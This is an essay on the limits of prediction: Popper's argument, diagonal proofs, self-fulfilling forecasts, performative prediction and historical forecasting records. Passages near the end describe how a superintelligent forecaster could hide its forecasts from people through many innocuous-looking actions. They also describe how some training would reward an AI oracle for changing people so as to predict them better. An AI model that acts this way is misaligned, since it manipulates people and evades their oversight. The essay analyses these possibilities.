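The argument has a gap, however, because a machine does not have to simulate every step. Suppose it will spend the hour adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time. At noon it can multiply 500,000 by 1,000,001 and know that its answer will be 500,000,500,000. To show that a machine cannot predict its own results, Popper has to rule out shortcuts like this one.

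Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, does so with a technique that the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns introduced in 1965. Every program gets exactly one hour to output "yes" or "no", and silence counts as "no". This removes the halting problem, because every program has a definite output when the hour ends. Suppose a program called FASTPREDICT could forecast any program's output, always with a minute to spare. A contrary program could then feed its own text to FASTPREDICT and output the opposite of the forecast. Reversing the forecast takes much less than a minute, so the contrary program finishes within the hour and its output counts. The forecast is therefore wrong, and FASTPREDICT cannot exist. Any method that forecasts every program correctly must sometimes take as long as the program itself, when both run on the same machine.

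This version matters most for a real machine because it doesn't depend on infinite time or memory. It does require the method to be general and the two programs to run at the same speed. Shortcuts can still exist for particular programs, as the adding example shows, but no list of shortcuts will cover everything the machine might do.

Lloyd sometimes claims that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand must put in at least as much effort as the person making it, but the theorem shows only that a general method must do so for some decisions. His own example is evidence against the stronger claim. For years he and his wife ate lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but his wife correctly predicted that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

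### Wolpert's demons

These proofs are about programs of the kind Turing described, so they might not apply to a superintelligence that used physics no ordinary computer can imitate. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves limits that apply to such a machine too, because he assumes almost nothing about how the predictor works.

He begins with the set of all possible histories of a universe. In each history *u*, a device starts out in some setup X(*u*), which might be a scientist considering a certain question, and ends with a conclusion Y(*u*), which is either yes or no. Let Γ(*u*) be whatever the device is supposed to find out, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. Wolpert says that the device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that

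whenever X(*u*) = *x*, Y(*u*) is "yes" exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ.

In other words, at least one way of setting up the device guarantees the right answer. The definition is generous, since a device can meet it even if it gets the right answer by accident.

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y, and let γ be "no". The device would need a setup in which its conclusion is "yes" exactly when its conclusion is "no", which is impossible. Suppose, for example, that at nine o'clock you ask a friend whether the answer he gives you at ten will be "no", and he must answer yes or no then. Either answer will be wrong, however long he thinks about it.

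For any device, there is something about the universe that it cannot be sure of getting right. Wolpert calls this a Laplace's demon theorem. The theorem assumes that the device is part of the universe, that it must conclude either yes or no, that both conclusions are possible, and that only a guaranteed right answer counts. It does not assume chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on the device's speed, and it holds even in a universe with finitely many states.

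Wolpert's limit also applies to a group of predictors working together. Laplace could add a second demon to predict whatever the first one can't, a third for whatever the second can't, and an overseer to decide which demon should handle each question. Wolpert counts Laplace and all his demons as a single device. Like any other device, it has a setup and a conclusion, so there is something it cannot infer. This proves what Popper said about interacting "societies" of predictors.

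Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, gives the conclusion in a form closer to Popper's. No computer can reliably predict the future state of every system outside it before that state comes about, even when given the system's present state. This holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, has human beings as components, or has been given the correct prediction beforehand. The proof does not require a computer that can refer to itself, but it does require a universe that could contain a second computer as powerful as the first. Wolpert remarks that this condition holds for any computer people will ever build.

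Having the right answer beforehand doesn't help because the theorem isn't about foresight. Wolpert points out that his results apply equally to memory, observation and control, so they also imply that no machine can have an infallible memory of the past. This limit doesn't make historical research pointless. Since the theorem rules out perfect records of the past as firmly as perfect forecasts, it can't explain why the future would be harder to know than the past, as Popper's argument requires.

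Wolpert also proves a theorem about pairs of devices, which matters more for a superintelligence. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other, so that neither controls what the other is working on. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other. For example, suppose Bob is asked whether Alice's answer will be "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob's answer will be something other than "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right, however intelligent they are.

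The theorem does allow one of them to infer the other. Wolpert says that in any collection of distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the rest. Rival superintelligences therefore can't all predict one another perfectly, but the theorem doesn't rule out a single machine that predicts everybody else.

### Predicting somebody else

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point about all arguments from self-reference. He says they can't stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has a little more computing power than he does. The theorem that limits her is nearly tight, because a single program that takes *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. The gap is that small only for enormous inputs, and a practical simulation takes longer. But if Alice has Bob's program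 and a machine a hundred times as fast as his, she will usually know his answer well before he does.

Aaronson adds that if Alice tells Bob her prediction, he may defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. If the prediction was correct, Bob would have good evidence that she knew what he was going to do.

CONTRARY defeats a secret forecast by running its own copy of the forecaster. Bob could do the same to Alice only if he had her program and could finish running it before he had to act. A human scientist cannot run a superintelligence in her head, or on all the computers in her department, so she cannot defeat its forecasts this way. A society could, if it had machines as fast as the forecaster and knew how the forecaster worked.

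Alice is more likely to lack information about Bob. Aaronson says this is why he is not concerned with the computational obstacles. He asks whether any technology could collect enough information about a living brain, without destroying it, to give accurate probabilities for what the person will do, and he takes seriously the possibility that none could. That would limit a superintelligence too, and better reasoning would not remove the limit. But this is a question about physics and brains, which diagonal arguments don't address. Lloyd's wife also made her predictions without a scan of his brain.

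The proofs also concern forecasts that are certain to be right, which almost no forecaster makes. A contrary program can still make a forecaster who gives probabilities do badly, by outputting "yes" whenever the forecaster puts the chance of "yes" below a half and "no" otherwise. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and no forecaster can do better than that on contrary programs.

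On everything else she can do as well as her knowledge allows. Suppose that one question in a thousand concerns a contrary program, that she says 50 per cent for those, and that she scores 0.01 on the rest. Her overall score is then

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0102.

The proofs guarantee that she will not reach 0, but they allow her to come very close. Lloyd reports a similar result for the halting problem, where every algorithm must sometimes fail but better and better algorithms can lower the failure rate.

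Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an AI system cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions of a chaotic system will stay accurate. The proof is only a sketch, and the limit again applies to a method that would work in every case. Weather forecasters judge how many days ahead they can predict by checking their past forecasts, and a machine could do the same.

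### From outputs to discoveries

Popper can derive statement 2, about the growth of scientific knowledge, from these proofs only if discoveries are among the outputs the predictor cannot predict. But the output PREDICT fails to predict is what CONTRARY returns when it runs on its own text, and the answer Wolpert's demon cannot get right is an answer about itself. Neither is a discovery, and history doesn't depend on either.

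The proofs are more relevant to science if we consider a machine that does research. Suppose that at nine in the morning a machine starts looking for the prime factors of a twenty-digit number by trying every possible divisor in turn. If the number has factors other than 1 and itself, the smallest is less than ten billion, so at a million divisors a second the machine will finish in under three hours. At nine it can predict that it will have discovered the factors by noon, but not what they will be.

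Alice, if she made the number by multiplying two primes together, is in the teacher's position and knows the factors at nine.

Research seldom has a deadline like this. A machine might instead look for a proof of a mathematical conjecture by going through all possible proofs in order of length and stopping when it finds one that works. Whether it ever stops is a halting problem, and Turing's theorem implies that no method can tell, for every conjecture, whether such a search will succeed. There is therefore no general way to predict even whether a discovery will occur, which Popper's remark about today and tomorrow could not show. This limit applies to an outside forecaster as much as to the machine itself, and more computing power doesn't remove it.

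But Turing's theorem only limits methods that must work for every conjecture. Mathematicians often have good reasons to think that a particular conjecture is true and within reach, and they can be right nine times out of ten without a method that always works. They can't use the theorem to work out which conjectures will surprise them, or whether surprises will be common.

The abstract of *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes Popper as arguing that nobody can *completely* predict the growth of knowledge from within the world. The proofs establish this claim, but Statement 2 leaves out the word "completely". A forecaster who can foresee nine-tenths of next century's science and one who can foresee none of it are both unable to predict it completely, but Popper's argument against historicism works only if we are like the second.

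Popper had another reason for thinking that the limit extends from a predictor to the world around it. According to Takács, he held that once a system gets information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the two form one system and the predictor is again predicting itself. If this always made prediction impossible, a superintelligence could not forecast any society it interacted with.

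But a machine can sometimes predict its own results, as the program that prints 7 on Friday shows. Engineers routinely design an autopilot to predict where the aircraft will be, allowing for the autopilot's own corrections. An earlier writer on predictability claimed that a prediction cannot allow for the effect of a person's learning it, and Wolpert objects that control theory, the mathematics that engineers use for such systems, shows otherwise. A machine that steers a society can include in its forecast whatever it has already decided to do, but not the inventions it hasn't yet made.

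## Thought experiments about forecasts that reach the people forecast

Publishing a forecast tells people something new, and they may act differently because of it. Popper called this the Oedipus effect. In the Greek legend, an oracle warns King Laius that his son will kill him, so Laius orders a servant to abandon the baby. As a result, the son, Oedipus, grows up without knowing who his father is and kills him in a quarrel on the road.

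Popper recalls in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that the name "Oedipus effect" was also a dig at psychoanalysts, who had overlooked how often their own theories influenced their patients' dreams. For a time he thought the effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones. He gave up this view because an expectation can help to fulfil itself in biology too. Working out why he had been wrong gave him the initial idea for his 1950 paper on self-prediction. According to *Popper and the Oedipus effect*, he never resolved the inconsistencies that the effect created in his work. But he seems to have been right that it doesn't separate the social sciences from the natural ones, because even a simple electric circuit can react to a forecast.

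Sociologists usually call this effect a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term Robert Merton coined in 1948. In Merton's example, depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Merton also described the reverse, a "suicidal" prophecy, which makes people act in ways that prevent it from coming true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that in a self-fulfilling prophecy at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, as when the depositors think the bank was unsound all along.

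This makes public forecasters hard to judge by their records. Biggs cites an experiment by Salganik and Watts in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular. A critic who announces next month's hits could therefore have an excellent record without knowing much about music. To find out whether the announcements were making the songs popular, you would have to see what happened when the critic announced different songs.

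### The paradox of predictability

Takács describes a superintelligent forecaster, SIP9000, that has to predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. The universe is deterministic, and SIP9000 knows every law of physics, understands the wiring completely and has all the computing power it needs. It must announce its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit called the Negator detects which button it has pressed and lights the other bulb, so the forecast is wrong even though SIP9000 knows about the circuit from the start.

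Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct the general argument behind such cases, which they call the paradox of predictability. A forecaster writes down a forecast *P* of an action *A* that somebody will take later. Both *P* and *A* can be only 0 or 1, such as a no or a yes in a referendum. The forecast is correct if

*P* = *A*.

But if the voter hears the forecast and always does the opposite, then

*A* = not-*P*.

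Together these give *P* = not-*P*, which is false whether *P* is 0 or 1. More computing power doesn't help, because the equation has no solution.

This difficulty arises only when the forecaster is embedded (part of the system it predicts and able to affect it), the forecast reaches the subject, and the subject defies it. An outside forecaster, which has no effect on the system, can foresee that the embedded forecaster will write 0 and that the voter will then choose 1, so it can correctly predict 1.

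Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the starting conditions already fix both *P* and *A*. An outside observer's forecast is a third quantity, which can be set equal to *A*. The embedded forecaster's only forecast is *P*, which can't be adjusted to match *A*, so the two may or may not be equal.

The paradox limits what a forecaster can truthfully announce to its subject, but an embedded forecaster may still know what the subject will do. Suppose it is built to write 0 whenever it finds no solution. It can then work out that it will write 0 and that the voter will choose 1. It can't announce this by writing 1, because then the voter would choose 0.

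### The debate about defiance

The paradox goes back to a debate about free will in the 1960s, which Rummens and Cuypers review. Donald MacKay held that a forecast of someone's choice is true only if it would remain true after the person had heard and believed it. By that standard, no forecast of a human action is true in advance, even if the brain is deterministic. The standard seems too strict, because a forecast locked in a drawer can be true even if showing it to the person would have made it false.

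Michael Scriven thought the paradox revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. In his version, the subject has the same information and abilities as the forecaster, so he works out the forecast without being told it and then defies it, much as the contrary program in the halting-problem proof does. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the information may still determine what he will do, and that an outside observer could derive it. They also point out that defiance isn't unique to humans, since an engineer can build it into a machine.

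Lewis and Richardson, who answered Scriven in 1966, were among those who thought the result depended on who could calculate faster, since a fast enough forecaster could wait until the subject had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by fixing the time of the forecast in advance. That seems fair, because a prediction that arrives a millisecond before the choice hardly counts as a forecast.

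Popper claimed that a forecaster and the subject it affects form one system. Takács uses this claim against Rummens and Cuypers, who treat the two as separate. She imagines Peter, a man with a deterministic brain, whose computer shows him what he will decide. Reading the prediction changes his brain, so the calculation is out of date. If the computer recalculates to include this effect, reading the new answer changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never get ahead of the process.

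But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If the screen shows that he will have coffee, he will remember reading it and may have coffee anyway. The computer has to find a forecast that Peter will carry out after reading it, and Takács doesn't show that there can never be one.

The computer can look for a forecast that will still be true after Peter sees it, without predicting its own announcement. It can make a conditional forecast for each thing it might say, such as "if the screen says tea, he will have coffee" and "if the screen says coffee, he will have coffee". It then shows "coffee". To do this, it has to know about Peter, but it doesn't have to foresee its own future discoveries.

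### Forecasts that survive publication

Rummens and Cuypers write the general case as *P* = *f*(*P*), where *P* is the forecast and *f* gives the subject's response to each possible forecast. They think such equations usually have no solution. But with two options, 0 and 1, the subject can respond in only four ways: always choose 0, always choose 1, do as the forecast says, or do the opposite. An accurate forecast exists in every case but the last.

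Their view is more plausible for a very detailed forecast. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a person reading a complete and correct book of his own life. If each entry had an independent three-in-four chance of staying true after he read it, a book with only twenty entries would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being entirely correct. A forecaster who published fewer entries would have a better chance of getting them all right.

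Economists found a more general reply. Suppose a pollster knows that after she publishes a forecast *p* of a candidate's share of the vote, the share will be 0.3 + 0.5*p*, because some voters like to back a winner. If she publishes 0.3, the candidate gets 0.45. If she publishes 0.45, the candidate gets 0.525. But she can solve

*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*,

which gives *p* = 0.6. She publishes 0.6, and the candidate gets 0.6.

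Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that this example generalizes. Let *f*(*p*) be the vote share after a forecast *p*, with both between 0 and 1. At *p* = 0 the share can't be lower than the forecast, and at *p* = 1 it can't be higher. If *f* has no jumps, the share must therefore equal the forecast for some value of *p*, called a fixed point. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer extends the result to many quantities at once, such as the prices of all the goods in a market.

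This result does not apply to a person who always defies a forecast, because his response is discontinuous. Suppose he takes the stairs if the published chance *p* of his doing so is below a half, and the lift otherwise. His actual chance of taking the stairs drops from 1 to 0 at *p* = 0.5, so it never equals the forecast. If instead he takes the stairs with probability 1 − *p*, his response is continuous and there is a fixed point at *p* = 0.5, where the forecast is accurate but predicts his choice no better than a coin toss.

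Votes are counted in whole numbers, so an election result also moves in jumps. But if there are a thousand voters and no two of them change their minds at the same value of *p*, each jump is a thousandth of the vote, and some published forecast will be right to within one vote. In this respect a large society is easier to forecast than one stubborn person, unless everyone in it changes their mind at the same value of *p*.

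Finding the fixed point is harder. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose belief is only half as strong as the pollster thinks, so the candidate's share is really 0.3 + 0.25*p*. The accurate forecast is then 0.4, and if she publishes 0.6, the candidate gets 0.45. A superintelligence might well estimate such responses better than a pollster, but it would need evidence about how people respond to *its* forecasts, and that evidence would be scarce at first.

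Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. A superintelligence, whose advantage would lie partly in using far more data than anyone else, might therefore have to leave some of what it knew out of its public forecasts to keep them accurate.

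A forecaster has a better chance of success when it can try repeatedly. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes players who see a public prediction before each round of a game and choose their best response to it. The forecasting algorithm is roughly calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Its predictions are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by departing alone. So forecasts can be reliable even though people respond to them, at least when those people aren't trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

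### When several forecasts would come true

People's response to a forecast can also have more than one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If all the depositors are trackers and believe the forecaster completely, either "everyone will withdraw" or "nobody will withdraw" can come true if announced.

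Palacio-Vera shows that in such a group an accurate public forecast can be possible even when an accurate private one isn't. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the depositors would otherwise have done, because they will do whatever it announces. This is better described as giving instructions than as foresight. A trusted superintelligence could predict a good deal of history this way without understanding much of it.

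Groups with many hermits behave differently. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and the crowd settles at a level that doesn't depend on any announcement. The forecaster then needs to know that level but not how much people believe the forecast.

Biggs gives Marxism as an example of a theory that could fulfil itself, because people who believe revolution is inevitable may start one. Such a revolution would count as a success for Marx's forecast, but it wouldn't show that a law of history was behind it.

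### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower will probably default, the bank charges him more interest, and the extra interest makes him more likely to default.

"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two things a forecaster might aim for. A performatively stable forecast is the most accurate one for the world that results from publishing it. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest error when each forecast is scored against the world that publishing it would produce. The two can be quite different.

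Suppose the chance of a strike is 0.3 + 0.5*p* after a union publishes a forecast *p*. As with the election, the stable forecast is 0.6. Its expected Brier score is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the union says instead that a strike is certain, the chance rises to 0.8. The forecast is wrong only when there is no strike, so its expected score is

0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

A lower Brier score is better, so the union improves its score by exaggerating. The score normally rewards honest probabilities, but here it rewards false certainty because the announcement makes the outcome easier to predict.

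The forecast an AI system learns to give can depend on how its developers train it. The post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* deals with an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. A stop-gradient makes the training procedure ignore the forecast's influence on the outcome when it adjusts the forecast. In the strike example, this moves the forecast towards whatever chance resulted from publishing it, and it ends up at 0.6. A procedure that included the influence would move it to 1. Developers would have good reason not to train a superintelligence this second way, because it rewards a system for changing people to predict them better.

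Uncertainty about people's responses can also bias a forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) concerns a forecaster who knows that a policymaker will act on the forecast. The most accurate forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, but generally biased if the reaction is uncertain.

Suppose inflation will be 4 per cent if a central bank does nothing. For each percentage point in the published forecast, the bank will lower inflation either by 2 points or not at all, with equal chances. A forecast of 2 per cent is right on average, since inflation will be either 0 or 4 per cent, and the forecast's average squared error is 4. A forecast of 1.6 per cent leads to inflation of either 0.8 or 4 per cent, and its average squared error is only 3.2. But average inflation is then 2.4 per cent, so the forecast is too low on average. The forecaster accepts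 this bias because a lower forecast makes the bank's response vary less.

### Keeping the forecast secret

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by keeping its forecast secret. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson mentions a program he wrote that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked. It used simple patterns in what they had already typed to guess the next key, and was right about 70 per cent of the time. If it had displayed its guess before each key press, anyone could have made it wrong every time by pressing the other key.

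Besides the sealed envelope, Aaronson suggests a cryptographic commitment. The forecaster sends out an encrypted forecast and releases the key after the event, so nobody can read the forecast early and the forecaster can't change it later. The forecaster has to release every key for this to prove anything, because otherwise it could commit to both possible outcomes and reveal only the correct one.

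Aaronson thinks that if a person kept finding correct forecasts of his actions in sealed envelopes, his view of himself would change as much as if he had known the forecasts beforehand. Even a sealed forecast can therefore affect people once it is opened. For example, people who learn that a machine predicted their last election may behave differently in the next one.

Secrecy is harder for a forecaster that acts on its forecasts. Suppose a machine runs a country's grain reserve, and merchants think there is a 20 per cent chance that it expects a bad harvest. They know that it buys grain early nine times in ten when it expects one, and one time in ten when it doesn't. When they see it buying, they should raise their estimate to

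(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

People who see the machine buying will probably start buying too. To keep its forecast hidden, the machine would have to buy equally often whatever it expected, but then the forecast would not affect what it did. Any action that depends on a forecast can reveal something about that forecast to an observer who knows how the forecaster behaves.

A forecaster can act on its forecasts while making them harder for others to infer. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers learned from intercepted messages when Axis supply convoys would cross the Mediterranean. Before attacking, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane where the ships' crews would see it, so that the enemy would think the plane had found them. A superintelligence that acted in thousands of small ways, each with an ordinary explanation, could probably hide its forecasts from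 people quite well. It would have more trouble hiding them from an AI system about as capable as itself.

Popper wrote that a predictor would need a "one-way membrane" between itself and the system it predicts, so that information could get in without effects getting out. Rummens and Cuypers say no such membrane can physically exist, but that forecasters can often do without one. An astronomer can ignore the gravitational effect her calculations have on Jupiter. A machine that steers a society acts in order to affect it, so it can't ignore its effects. It can still allow for them, as the pollster does, if it knows how people will respond.

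A machine's knowledge of how people respond to its forecasts may not last. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people often go along with a forecast until they learn of a reason to reject it, for example that the forecaster is using it to manipulate them. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control". A machine might therefore measure people's responses accurately for years and then find that a leaked document had changed them in a week. To allow for this, it would have to forecast when people would find out what it was doing and how they would react.

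## The historical record of forecasting inventions and discoveries

People have published forecasts of inventions for more than a century. Checking them gives some idea of how often unforeseen discoveries make forecasts wrong, a question Popper's argument leaves open.

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to doubt it. Researchers at his Cambridge laboratory could release energy by firing protons at lithium, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

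Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times*. He later recalled that experts who said a thing couldn't be done always irritated him. While walking around Bloomsbury, he thought of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron can enter a nucleus easily because it has no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and the reaction would keep itself going. Rutherford's forecast was close to one of Merton's suicidal prophecies, because it prompted the idea that led to its failure.

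Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. A team under Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

Rutherford predicted that a discovery would never occur, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out correct predictions of that kind. Rutherford was wrong because he hadn't considered the possibility of a reaction that multiplies its own neutrons. Once physicists had considered it, they could estimate its probability, and early in 1939 Fermi guessed about ten per cent. H. G. Wells had done better than Rutherford with much less knowledge. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933. Wells had read about radium and had some grounds for expecting the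 discovery, but he got the date right by luck.

People retell this story because Rutherford was wrong. Other forecasts are equally memorable because they promised too much. *The same old historicism, now on AI* (Perone, 2017) quotes Steven Pinker's list of the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear cars that futurists promised in his childhood and that never arrived. Depending on which cases you collect, you can make experts look timid or gullible. To find out how often forecasts fail, you have to check every entry on a list fixed in advance.

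### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, including two-way pocket phones, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright reported that fewer than half of the hundred had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to steady improvement in the underlying technologies, such as computer chips.

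Suppose "very likely" means a 90 per cent chance, and 45 of the hundred forecasts came true. Kahn and Wiener's Brier score would then be

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent every time. For computing, with 80 per cent right, the same sum gives 0.17. So in one field they knew something worth knowing, and across the rest they would have done better to admit ignorance.

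This poor record doesn't quite support Popper. His argument concerns things nobody has thought of, and most of these failures were things people had thought of but never managed to build or never wanted enough to pay for. The record also doesn't count inventions that Kahn and Wiener failed to list, such as the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that Kary Mullis invented in 1983 and that transformed genetics and forensic science.

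### Discoveries that several people made

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Bell and Gray filed their telephone papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary ingredients and enough able people, somebody will put them together.

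Merton took this further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. He argued that a discovery with a single discoverer would often have been made by others too, because scientists who learn that a rival has published tend to abandon their own work. That would also explain why they hurry to publish.

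The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined a thousand ripe apples and a thousand men, each reaching for one apple at random. The chance that exactly *k* men reach for a given apple is then about

1 / (*e* × *k*!),

where *e* is 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *k*. About 184 apples should attract two men, 61 should attract three, and 15 should attract four, which is remarkably close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But the same formula leaves 368 apples with no one reaching for them. If Price's picture is right, a discovery can be ripe and still have more than a one in three chance of going unmade for the time being.

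This picture is a little too simple, because Merton counted eight discoveries with six discoverers each, while the formula predicts about 0.5. Some discoveries must be much riper than others. A forecaster would want to know which, but these lists were compiled after the discoveries were made. The lists also depend on what counts as the same discovery, since Newton thought of the calculus in terms of motion and Leibniz in terms of tiny differences. Still, they show that a forecaster can predict a discovery without knowing who will make it, and that the prediction can come true even if the person most likely to make it dies first.

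Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but almost nobody noticed. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns each published the same ratios from their own plant experiments, though historians still argue about when de Vries first read Mendel. A reader who had understood Mendel's paper in 1890 could have predicted what botanists would find ten years later, just as the teacher who knows Thales's theorem on Monday can predict what the class will learn.

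### Two proofs of one theorem

On 23 November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs, written by their models, of the theorem VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns a quantity called the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more products to add, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that lets a computer find it quickly. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut if a computer may only add and multiply.

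Researchers had therefore posed the question, and expected the answer, 47 years before anyone could prove it. They were less successful at predicting how it would be proved. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), explains that a long-running programme had attacked the problem through algebraic geometry, and that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. The proof divides into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, the technique also used to construct the contrary program that defeats PREDICT.

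There is some evidence that the two proofs were independent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the companies proved different bounds. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's model showed that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

2 to the power *c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)

for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's showed the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Either is enough, because any fixed power of *n* eventually falls behind. Somebody who had copied Anthropic's proof would hardly have ended up with a weaker result. The proofs share some ideas and differ at some key steps, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

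But Aaronson also thinks the techniques look similar, and the companies had plenty of ways to influence each other. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from early October, includes a weaker lower bound on how large a determinant must be to express a permanent, so anyone at Anthropic could have read it. Aaronson mentions in *Every call* (2026) that many earlier rumours about the laboratories' mathematical breakthroughs had turned out to be correct. Even without any mathematical detail, a rumour that a rival has solved a problem is a reason to spend another month of computing on it. The models had also presumably learned from much the same literature.

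By 张's account, the releases came about four hours apart, but the discoveries may have been further apart, since a company with a finished proof can publish it the moment a rival does. On 26 October both companies had announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain problems take to solve (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026). Two pairs of same-day announcements in a month can hardly be chance, so at least their timing wasn't independent.

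Independence is even harder to judge when two teams use the same model. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* reports that in July 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in California each solved the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They used it in different ways, but Merton would probably have counted the model only once. A better candidate for a true multiple came in November, when mathematicians announced a human-only proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis on the same day as one made with Claude, Anthropic's model. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists both proofs.

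I think the VP ≠ VNP case supports the claim that some discoveries are due, though its two discoverers resembled each other more than Darwin and Wallace did.

The next problem in line is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Almost everyone expects the answer to be no. Aaronson's confidence in that answer fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the October result and rose to 96 after VP ≠ VNP. He said a proof might come anywhere from the next day to a year later, and that nobody knew. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle the problem soon, because the new proof supplies no technique for the full power of computation. According to miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a reader's notice on a Czech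 technology site, Aaronson had begun to feel within days of his first post that a proof might not be far off. Aaronson and Fortnow were both well informed and had seen the same proofs, but they disagreed about when P versus NP would be settled, though both could say exactly what the discovery would settle.

### Forecasting a rate

A forecaster can also predict how fast a field will move while knowing nothing about the discoveries that will move it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and fifty years of such doublings give

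2,300 × 2²⁵ ≈ 77 billion.

Apple's M1 Max, one of the largest ordinary processors of 2021, had 57 billion transistors. Moore could not have described most of the inventions that kept the doubling going, such as machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. But his forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies planned their research around it.

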